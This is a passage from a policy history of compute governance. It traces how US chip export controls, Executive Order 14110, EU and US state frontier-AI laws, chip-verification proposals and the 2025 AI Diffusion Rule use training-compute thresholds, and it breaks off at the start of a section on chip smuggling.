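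The 2024 reporting proposal offers better evidence of borrowing from the export controls. To explain why a multiplication and an addition count as two operations, BIS used the formula D = A × B + C and cited industry convention. Its October 2023 definition of total processing performance gave the same formula and justification. The proposal also told cluster owners to ignore sparse rates, as BIS had told exporters in 2022. BIS issued the 2023 definition and the proposal within eleven months of each other, so officials very likely reused their own work. However, Nvidia describes its chips with a similar formula, so BIS could have taken it from the industry both times.

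The order's main threshold could not have come from the chip rules, which measure a chip's speed rather than the computation used to train a model. AI researchers had developed training compute as a measure, and *Frontier AI Regulation* had already suggested using it in law.

### The chip controls as a political precedent

The chip controls might also have helped by getting officials used to the idea of governing AI through hardware. The best evidence concerns cloud customers. Sastry and colleagues write that researchers had already proposed checks on these customers to close a possible loophole for rented chips in the October 2022 rule. Two of those colleagues, Lennart Heim and Janet Egan, had made some of the proposals, so they knew the history well but also had an interest in showing that their idea had mattered. BIS raised the same problem in the October 2023 revision, when it asked for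 advice on cloud customers training dual-use foundation models.

Executive Order 14110 cited cyberattacks as the reason for its cloud provisions and applied them to foreigners from every country, including allies. The identity checks came from Trump's 2021 order. The chip controls therefore help explain why the 2023 order added reports on AI training to an existing plan for cloud customers, but they did not produce the plan.

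The chip controls came before the reporting requirement for American developers, but the two had little other connection. The chip rule blocked most sales of advanced chips to China, while section 4.2 of the order asked American developers only for reports and did not refer to the chip controls. Kumayama and colleagues listed updated export controls and the voluntary commitments as separate parts of the administration's AI policy, and Sastry and colleagues treated export controls and reporting as separate examples of compute governance.

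Political support for the chip controls did not protect the reporting requirements. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, but left the controls on chips for China in place. Earlier that month, BIS had taken the threshold of 10^26 operations from domestic AI policy and used it in an export control for the first time, to decide which model weights needed a licence.

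## How later laws and proposals used compute

State legislators kept using the threshold of 10^26 operations after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. In December 2026 one California law with this threshold was in force, and two more, in New York and Illinois, were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union had chosen a number ten times lower. The table compares these laws with a California bill that failed in 2024:

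| Law | Threshold (operations) | What counts | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | All training, added together | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (June 2024 version) | 10^26, at a cost above $100 million | Training; separate limit of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | Safety plan, risk assessment, ability to shut the model down | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
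| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Original training and all later changes by the developer | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours and a filed disclosure statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Original training and material changes | Similar to New York, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

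### The European threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in the same category, for example if many businesses use it.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which was already on the market, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European threshold but below the American one. DeepSeek's V3, at just under 4 × 10^24, was below both. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the Act lets the EU update the number but gives no formula for it. If training compute doubles every six months, the largest runs grow tenfold in about 20 months. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and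 colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly.

EU negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, about six weeks after Biden signed his order. They probably knew the American figure, but the Act mentions neither the order nor the US export controls.

### California's two attempts

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 has the clearest link to the order. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March version covered models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the order's phrase. It also defined a computing cluster almost exactly as the order did, with the same connection speed and capacity, but left out the condition that the machines be in one data center. BIS left out the same condition in its proposal that September. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, wrote that the bill drew on concepts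 from the order. The bill's definitions of a model and a cluster did not use the export controls' measures of chip performance.

The March version also covered any model expected to perform about as well as one above the threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) shows that by June legislators had dropped that test and added a condition that the training compute cost more than $100 million at market prices. On H100s at 40 percent utilization, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost $139 million at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed. If the price fell below $1.44, a run of that size would no longer meet the cost condition. The condition would have protected smaller companies as computing became cheaper, but it would also have exempted models no safer than those the law had covered at higher prices.

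SB 1047 would also have imposed duties on the operators of large computing clusters. When a customer rented enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep the records for seven years and be able to shut the work down. These requirements would have covered American customers as well as foreign ones, while the order's cloud provisions applied only to foreign customers.

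California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he questioned whether regulation should be based on cost and computation. He warned of a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be at least as dangerous as those the bill covered. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings.

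Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, with the same threshold of 10^26. Legislators had kept the compute test despite the objection to it, and had mainly reduced what followed from crossing the threshold. SB 1047 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, while SB 53 relies on disclosure. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

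SB 53 requires developers to add the operations from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to those from initial training. BIS's 2024 proposal had left open whether to count them. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself used or intends to use, so a small company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model doesn't seem to become one.

In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* reports that legislators replaced this power with a yearly recommendation from the state's Department of Technology, first due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training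 that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also align the definitions with any federal ones where that fits the law's purposes. SB 53 doesn't mention the order or the chip controls, but its definition of a frontier model repeats wording from the order that also appears in SB 1047.

### New York and Illinois

The first version of New York's RAISE Act combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million. The final version uses California's definition and its $500 million revenue limit, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

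The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes further than California's by barring large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement about their ownership and contacts and pay their share of the regulator's costs. Like an export licence, this is a condition for doing business, but the state does not decide whether each model is safe enough. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

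The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The bill had become law by mid-July. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first US law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says developers must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says they must also publish a safety framework starting in 2028.

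The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the law as modeled on those of California and New York. The threshold in both states' laws can therefore be traced through California to Executive Order 14110, but it has no documented connection to the October 2022 rule.

The laws depend on developers to count their own operations. Ansari notes that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check the totals. An auditor in Illinois could examine a company's records, but would have difficulty finding a training run the company had left out.

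### Verifying training runs

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model from Google's DeepMind, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find such runs. Each advanced chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep the training data, settings and intermediate versions of its models. Inspectors would then take a sample of chips, ask the developer to explain the fingerprints, and rerun short stretches of training to check whether they gave the declared results.

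Sampling works because a large training run uses many chips. Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips, and a developer secretly uses 1,000 of them. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss all 1,000 is about 0.99^300, or 5 percent. If the developer uses only 10 chips, the chance of missing them all is 97 percent.

The method fails if the developer has chips the inspectors don't know about, so Shavit also wanted governments to track chips from the factory onward. Export controls already provide part of such a system, because BIS has a technical definition of an advanced chip and a few manufacturers are used to following its rules. But an export licence does not show what a chip calculated, and BIS has no licence records for chips that American companies buy at home. Shavit's scheme would still need the fingerprints, the inspectors and a list of chips in every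 participating country, including the United States.

### Checks on cloud customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim addressed the problem of rented chips in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They proposed that large cloud providers follow rules like those that require banks to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. A provider would add up the chip-hours each customer used and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of the regulatory threshold, without needing to look at the customer's data or code.

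The threshold of 10^26 operations takes 69 million chip-hours to reach, so a provider might issue a warning at half that, or about 35 million. But a customer could split the training equally among three providers, using 23 million chip-hours at each and triggering no warning. It would not need a fast connection between them, because it could train for a few weeks at one, copy the unfinished model to the next and carry on. The scheme therefore works only if providers pool their records and foreign providers take part.

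Ansari reports that software trained on power use, network traffic and similar signals has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Those tests involved cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work.

This proposal is directly linked to the October 2022 rule, which covered deliveries of chips but not their rental. It borrows the export-control practice of asking who the customer is and what the product is for. It also has to add continued monitoring after the sale, because a customer's total computing use changes every hour.

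### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues argued that governments can use compute for visibility (knowing who is developing advanced AI), allocation (influencing who can build which systems and when), and enforcement of rules on developers. They disagreed among themselves about which specific policies would be desirable.

In these terms, the export controls are mostly a form of allocation, because they deny chips to China. The framework also includes policies that expand access to compute, such as giving more of it to researchers outside the big companies or setting up a joint international AI project. BIS's licensing system is of little use for these policies, which need public money and a way to choose recipients.

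One enforcement idea, similar to the bandwidth test of October 2022, is for governments to limit the speed of connections between chips so that nobody can combine too many of them for a large training run. The limit would have to be very strict, since DeepSeek trained V3 over a network between servers that was far slower than the 2022 bandwidth limit. A general cap would also slow chips for every customer, including those doing harmless work, whereas BIS was trying to deny chips to one country.

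Sastry and colleagues suggested an international registry of AI chips to improve visibility. Export classifications could determine which chips belong in it. Keeping the registry accurate would require an identifier for each chip and a new entry whenever one was sold, moved or scrapped. Export licences can't provide this ongoing record because each covers a single transaction.

The paper also proposed limits on compute governance. It recommended that governments leave small-scale computing alone, protect privacy, periodically review which technologies they control, and use controls based on compute only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.

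### The start of a non-proliferation regime?

Haydn Belfield, another of the paper's lead authors, sees the 2022 and 2023 rules as the start of an unofficial "non-proliferation regime" for the most advanced AI chips, according to Ansari. Belfield proposes building on them with domestic regulation based on compute, an international AI agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, an allied partnership for developing frontier AI, and a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

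The comparison with nuclear nonproliferation fits the supply side, since uranium enrichment and advanced chipmaking both depend on rare equipment that a few suppliers can refuse to sell. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to work toward disarmament.

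The October 2022 rule had no such terms. China could not get the chips by accepting inspections, and the United States accepted no limits on its own AI. The rule is closer to an agreement among nuclear suppliers than to the treaty, although at first the United States acted without other suppliers. The controls give Belfield's regime a list of restricted goods and some leverage, but the regime would still need binding promises from the suppliers and a reason for the excluded countries to join.

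### Designs for an international agreement

Several groups have worked out in detail how governments could verify limits on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight such proposals, mostly from 2025, and listed the measures in each. A selection shows how much they rely on export controls:

| Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
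| Registry of chip locations | 7 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 |
| Reports of compute use | 5 |
| Export controls on AI chips | 3 |
| Customer checks by compute providers | 2 |

In proposed international agreements, export controls matter mainly for keeping chips from countries that don't join. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) uses them most extensively. It would restrict exports of AI chips, some other chips and chipmaking equipment. It would also limit outsiders' access to cloud computing and move chips into monitored facilities.

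Koopmanschap and Barten's own model borrows more directly from the October rule. They would apply a presumption of denial to sales of chips and chipmaking equipment outside the agreement, and they cite Gregory Allen, an analyst who wrote about the rule in 2022. In their model, though, access to the chips would depend on membership, so any company, Chinese or American, could have them if it was in a monitored facility but not otherwise.

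These designs have to add ways to monitor and control chips after delivery. Ansari points out that the export controls assume officials can verify how buyers use chips, notice diversion through third countries and prevent access through the cloud, but do not provide the means to do any of this. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements could provide some of those means. Other designs need new features inside the chips, most of which do not yet exist in a form that a rival government could trust.

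Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips, because so few factories make them, and could control known facilities, if necessary by cutting their power. Finding existing chips is harder. They cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to an owner, but located the buildings that held only 15 percent of the total. Its search covered only large sites, and a government with inspectors and intelligence services could find more.

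Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. A cluster of that size needs about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, so a run at this threshold would be difficult to hide. If an agreement had to prohibit runs of 10^24 operations, 1,000 H100s could finish one in 29 days using about a tenth of the power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous models require less compute.

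### The case against compute thresholds

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that this amount had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. A fixed threshold would miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

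Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. The small model gains some of the large one's abilities for a fraction of the compute. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, the original version of New York's RAISE Act also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The final version, following California's definition, has no such clause. A company could therefore distill a rival's frontier model with 10^25 operations and remain outside the law if it had trained nothing larger.

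Developers now spend more compute after the initial training. SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but not the compute a model uses while answering. Reasoning models often do better when they can work on a problem for longer, so two copies of the same model can perform differently despite having the same training compute.

Leading models do not always need more training compute than their predecessors, either. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 in 2025 than it had used for GPT-4.5 a few months earlier, because it concentrated on improving the model after its initial training. V3 was competitive with leading models of 2024, but its training compute was less than 40 percent of even the European threshold. These cases are stronger evidence against compute thresholds than Newsom's point about specialized models, because they involve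 the general-purpose models the laws were written for.

Defenders reply that a threshold only selects the models that deserve a closer look. Heim and Leonie Koessler made this argument in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Before training starts, developers know roughly how much compute they will use, but nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. Regulators can use the compute estimate as a first filter, then base any stricter requirements on tests of the finished model.

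This answer works well for models that a threshold covers unnecessarily. Under SB 53, the developer of a harmless model above 10^26 loses some time on paperwork. The answer is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines them. The EU's power to designate smaller models helps if the Commission hears about them. California's yearly review could lead to a better definition, but only if the legislature acts on it.

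An error in a compute threshold does much more harm when the threshold determines what is allowed than when it only triggers a report. BIS's chip limits largely determine whether a Chinese buyer can get a chip, and a treaty banning training above a certain size would use the threshold as the prohibition itself. A rough threshold is therefore less of a problem in existing frontier AI laws than in the proposed international agreements, which depend more heavily on compute.

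### Controls on China and cooperation with China

A regime that covers the most advanced AI would need China's participation, which the October 2022 rule may have made harder to get. Chinese officials saw the rule as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They could easily see a chip registry or location checks as part of the same policy, with the added risk of espionage. The controls also gave China another reason to build its own chip industry. The more it succeeds, the less governments can learn or enforce through today's few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues listed this kind of decoupling among the risks of compute governance, and Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated long enough for the necessary verification technology to mature.

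Supporters of the controls can answer that the controls give the United States something to trade, because China has little reason to accept inspections in exchange for chips it can already buy. Rivals have also cooperated on arms control while limiting trade. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s, when CoCom was restricting exports to the Soviet bloc.

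That precedent is only partly reassuring, because both superpowers already had nuclear weapons and the treaty limited other countries. The chip controls are meant to keep China itself behind, so an agreement would require the United States to give up some of its lead. The argument about leverage also depends on Washington's willingness to relax the controls in return for verified limits, and the October 2022 rule included no such offer.

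## Data-center authorizations and the AI Diffusion Rule, 2024 to January 2025

The October 2022 controls applied to individual chips and individual supercomputers. By 2024, companies in the Gulf states and elsewhere wanted tens of thousands of advanced chips for new data centers. The risk in such a sale depended less on the chip than on who ran the data center, who rented computing time there and how well the operator guarded it. In autumn 2024 BIS began to approve data centers and their operators, and in January 2025 it made this approach part of the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule.

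### A program for trusted buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had a way to approve foreign buyers in advance. Its *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) created the Validated End-User (VEU) program, which let vetted civilian companies in China receive certain listed goods without a licence for each order. That October, BIS added India to the program, and its *Approved End-Users and Respective Eligible Items for the People's Republic of China* (2007) named the first approved companies. They included the chipmaker SMIC, which BIS put on the Entity List in 2020.

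Each approval covered specific goods at specific addresses, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could withdraw it. In 2025 BIS removed the Chinese operations of Samsung and SK hynix from the program, along with a former Intel plant in Dalian.

BIS announced a version for data centers on 30 September 2024, and the rule appeared in the Federal Register two days later. Data centers could apply in any country where advanced AI chips needed a licence, except those under a US arms embargo. That excluded China, the country for which BIS had designed the original program. An applicant had to tell BIS about:

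- Its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented this, and how much computing power each kind of use required.
- Its ownership, and any business with organizations on the Entity List or on US military and sanctions lists.
- Physical security, including who could enter and how the operator monitored the site.
- Cybersecurity, including compliance with NIST standards, network design, activity logs, plans for handling incidents and, for cloud companies, how they managed their customers' access.
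- Its suppliers, and how it would keep prohibited equipment out.

The applicant also had to accept visits by US officials, and BIS would consider whether the applicant's government had promised that the technology would be safe. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decided on applications. Approved operators reported twice a year on their stock of chips, their customers and what those customers used the computing power for.

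In return, suppliers could ship any eligible item the data center needed without applying for individual licences. The operator could use the items only at its own approved sites. Suppliers to a refused applicant could still apply for ordinary licences. BIS expected ten applications.

BIS could attach conditions to an approval, such as a ban on providing computing power above a set threshold to countries of concern. The export rules did not yet cover renting chips, but an operator that wanted approval could agree to such a limit. The program therefore gave BIS some control over remote access, though only in data centers whose operators applied.

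### A licence for every destination

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world but exempted many buyers. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule.

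BIS called the AI Diffusion Rule a "logical extension" of the earlier controls, which were based on the assumption that even a few advanced chips could help an adversary's military. The new rule covered sales to everyone else and was meant to limit where companies could assemble enough chips to train the most advanced models.

The AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three groups. The middle group had about 120 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025).

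| Group | Members | Upper-tier data-center chips |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No licence for companies with headquarters in the group, if they certify how they will use the chips |
| Middle group | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | Small orders exempt; licences up to a national limit; larger amounts for authorized data centers |
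| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran and others | Presumption of denial |

BIS wrote that the partners had measures to prevent diversion and that their companies were likely to use advanced AI in the common interest. The exception depended on where a company had its headquarters as well as where the data center was, so a Polish company could not use it to equip a data center in Germany. Partner companies also had to promise not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model above the rule's threshold for model weights.

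A separate exception let private manufacturers outside the embargoed countries receive chips to build and test servers. BIS also exempted gaming chips everywhere except in the embargoed countries, where the existing notification system continued. For notified sales, exporters now had to state the chip's memory bandwidth, which was not part of the 2023 test, and the combined TPP of any cluster that would include the chip.

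### National limits in H100s

BIS had used total processing performance (TPP) to classify individual chips. In the Diffusion Rule it added up the TPP of all the chips a buyer or a country received. Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million TPP under licence from 2025 through 2027. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

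BIS would review applications within the limit with a presumption of approval and deny any beyond it. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count toward the limit, and chips that broke or were resold stopped counting. A government could get the limit raised to as much as double by giving the United States security assurances.

Under the small-order exception, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer rather than through a distributor, and send BIS the buyer's written statement that it was within the limit.

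For larger projects, BIS split the data-center program in two. One part was a national authorization, which any company headquartered outside the embargoed countries could apply for. A company had a separate limit in each country where BIS approved it, and the limit rose each quarter until 2027. BIS set these limits about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

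| Limit | Million TPP | H100s | Time to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 | 49,900 | 59 days |
| National authorization, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 73 days |
| National authorization, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 29 days |
| National authorization, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 9 days |

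The limits for national authorizations are exact multiples of 15,825, which is the H100's TPP within rounding, so officials almost certainly chose round numbers of H100s and converted them. Because the limits were stated in TPP, fewer of the newer, more powerful chips would be needed to reach them. Roughly 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, would use up a country's allocation.

The table also shows that the country allocation was large enough for one developer, using all 49,900 chips in a single cluster, to perform 10^26 operations in about two months. But the allocation covered every licensed buyer in the country for three years, and BIS expected leading developers to have far larger clusters by 2027.

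The universal authorization let companies from the United States and the partner countries build data centers almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries without using up the host country's allocation. A company could place at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the partner group, and at most 7 percent in any single non-partner country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore put up to 70,000 in India, but had to keep at least 500,000 at home.

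These percentages gave BIS some control over where American companies built their data centers, including those with no Chinese customers. The October 2022 rule had no comparable provision.

### Security as the price of access

BIS attached security conditions to both authorizations. The conditions covered buildings, computer networks, staff and suppliers, and drew on FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed authorization. A universal operator had to give BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site.

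The conditions addressed three ways an adversary could benefit from a foreign data center. Inventory reports and inspections would make it harder to remove chips. Limits on customers would stop a Chinese developer from renting them. Cybersecurity and staff vetting would protect the models stored there, which a thief could copy without moving any hardware.

This was closer to the safety condition missing from the October 2022 rule. A data center in Kenya or Brazil could get more chips by accepting inspections and improving its security, but a company headquartered in China still could not, regardless of where its data center was or how secure it was.

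### Controlling model weights

The rule also created ECCN 4E091, a classification for the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. A company needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with a presumption of denial if the recipient was headquartered outside the partner group. But companies headquartered within the group could receive the weights without a licence, and could store them in most other countries if the data center met certain security conditions.

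Customers abroad could still use the models over the internet. BIS was trying to control who had the weights, because anyone with them can remove a developer's safeguards more easily and run the model without the developer's knowledge. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organization gaining permanent access to a model's full abilities.

BIS described training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models below it were already in use around the world and available from foreign developers. It counted fine-tuning and other later training toward the threshold, so a developer could not avoid the control by dividing the work into stages.

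BIS exempted open models, whose developers publish the weights. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. It also planned to exempt closed models that were less capable than the best open model, since an adversary would have no reason to steal them.

The legal text did not quite achieve this. It exempted models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model, so it compared compute rather than capability. If an efficient developer had published a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that performed as well as a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26, the closed model would apparently have stayed under control, even though anyone could download an equally capable one. Better algorithms would have made such cases more common.

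### How the two measures worked together

The AI Diffusion Rule used total processing performance (TPP) to determine how much hardware a buyer could obtain, and the number of training operations to determine which models needed a licence. BIS connected the two measures in three ways.

The AI Diffusion Rule based the limits for national authorizations on the size of the clusters that the largest models would need. Dividing total processing performance (TPP) by 16 gives trillions of 16-bit operations per second, so the country allocation is 4.9 × 10^19 operations per second, about half the capacity at which Executive Order 14110 required a cluster to be reported.

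BIS also used training compute to limit what partner companies did with their chips. These companies could rent chips to a customer from India for ordinary work, but not enough to train a model covered by 4E091. BIS told American cloud companies to treat a request for that much computing power as a warning sign if it came from the US subsidiary of a company outside the partner group. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to send the finished model abroad.

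The third connection extended US jurisdiction to models trained in other countries. The foreign direct product rule already covered some goods that foreign factories made with American equipment. BIS now treated a data center as such a factory, with the chips as its essential equipment and the model's weights as its product. If an Emirati company trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on H100s in Abu Dhabi, it would need a licence to send the weights to India, even if it had no American employees or software.

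BIS took much of this design from the October 2022 controls, including the 3A090 classification, the method of scoring chips, the foreign direct product rule for chips and the presumption of denial. The headquarters test came from the 2023 revision, and the authorizations grew out of the 2007 program. The model threshold came from domestic AI policy. BIS quoted Executive Order 14110 to define model weights, which is direct evidence of borrowing, but it did not credit the order for the 10^26 figure.

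Under the order, a developer that crossed 10^26 operations had to file a report, while under the Diffusion Rule, crossing the same threshold could prevent it from sending its own model to a customer.

### The case for the rule

Supporters thought the existing controls were too easy to evade. A Chinese company that could not buy chips at home could set up a subsidiary or find a reseller in a country with no licence requirement. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a 2023 Center for a New American Security (CNAS) paper by Tim Fist of CNAS and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had recommended requiring licences for AI chips bound for key third countries. A worldwide licence requirement would at least have produced records of where large shipments went.

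A second concern was that American companies might put their largest clusters, and with them the most advanced training, in other countries that could offer cheap energy and quick building permits. Lennart Heim, by then at the research organization RAND, examined the rule in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) as an attempt to use the American lead in chips to shape AI development abroad. The United States could ask for security in return for chips while buyers had few alternatives.

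BIS also argued that the most advanced AI should spread in stages, so that governments would have time to understand each generation of models and develop safety measures before the weights and largest clusters reached more countries. BIS quoted a presidential memorandum warning that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked protections. This was a much broader reason for an export control than that of the 2022 rule, which had treated AI as a tool of the Chinese state.

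Anthropic, which develops frontier models and stood to benefit from limits on its foreign competitors, supported the rule in April 2025 but wanted a lower limit on small orders. A smuggler could have registered several buyers and ordered up to 1,700 H100s for each. Thirty buyers could have received 51,000 chips in a year, more than a country's three-year allocation, without any of them counting toward that allocation.

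### The case against it

The country groups offended governments that considered themselves close to Washington. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were partners, although goods normally move freely within the EU's single market. On the day BIS released the rule, two senior European commissioners objected to the restrictions on the other 17 and argued that sales to Europe were an opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO ally, had the same allocation as countries with no American security guarantee, and India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same allocation as Malta.

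Nvidia, which had the most sales to lose, called the rule "misguided" and said that officials had drafted it in secret. It also complained that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers, which was technically true, but the exception for gaming chips removed most of the practical effect. The complaint about secrecy was stronger, because BIS accepted comments only after issuing the rule, even though it was regulating sales to friendly countries and had given companies four months to comply.

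The administrative burden is hard to estimate. BIS expected about 800 additional submissions a year, fewer than the 1,700 applications it had predicted for the much narrower 2022 rule. A large cloud company could spread the cost of a universal authorization over dozens of data centers, but a small foreign operator would face similar security requirements for a single one and might buy computing power from an American company instead.

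Critics' most important argument was that the limits would help Chinese suppliers. Before the rule's release, the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, warned Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that arbitrary limits would cede the world market to competitors. A government planning data centers for the next decade might reasonably avoid a supplier whose home government could cap deliveries at 50,000 chips.

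In early 2025 Chinese companies had few advanced chips to spare for export, so most buyers could not have switched immediately. But national limits could have given buyers a reason to support Chinese suppliers until those suppliers caught up. The United States would then have lost the sales and the ability to set security conditions.

In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported the rule's security standards but opposed its numerical limits. Standards could protect chips and model weights in a country of any size, but without limits, enough well-guarded data centers could still move much of the world's AI training outside the United States and its partners. Whether that would be dangerous depends on how far Washington can trust the host governments, and the rule set a uniform allocation regardless of the differences between them.

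The law firm Gibson Dunn predicted in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate officials under President Trump. But BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

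## Evidence of chip smuggling, 2022 to 2026

Supporters of the AI Diffusion Rule argued that chips were reaching China through countries where exporters needed no licence. The main examples are Malaysia and Singapore, where most buyers could still receive H100s without a licence after the October 2023 revision. Reporters, researchers and prosecutors have shown that smuggling took place on a large scale, but the total remains uncertain by a factor of five or more.

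Smuggling here means moving controlled chips into China without the required licence. It excludes the A800s, H800s and H20s that Chinese companies bought while Nvidia could lawfully sell them, and chips they rented in other countries.

### Press reports, listings and trade records

In a 2023 CNAS paper, Fist and Grunewald guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would enter China that year. Early press reports described sales of a few dozen chips at a time, mostly A100s. These sales were not clear evidence of smuggling, because Chinese companies could have stockpiled A100s before October 2022. The H100 went on sale after the controls began, so an H100 in China is much better evidence of a violation.

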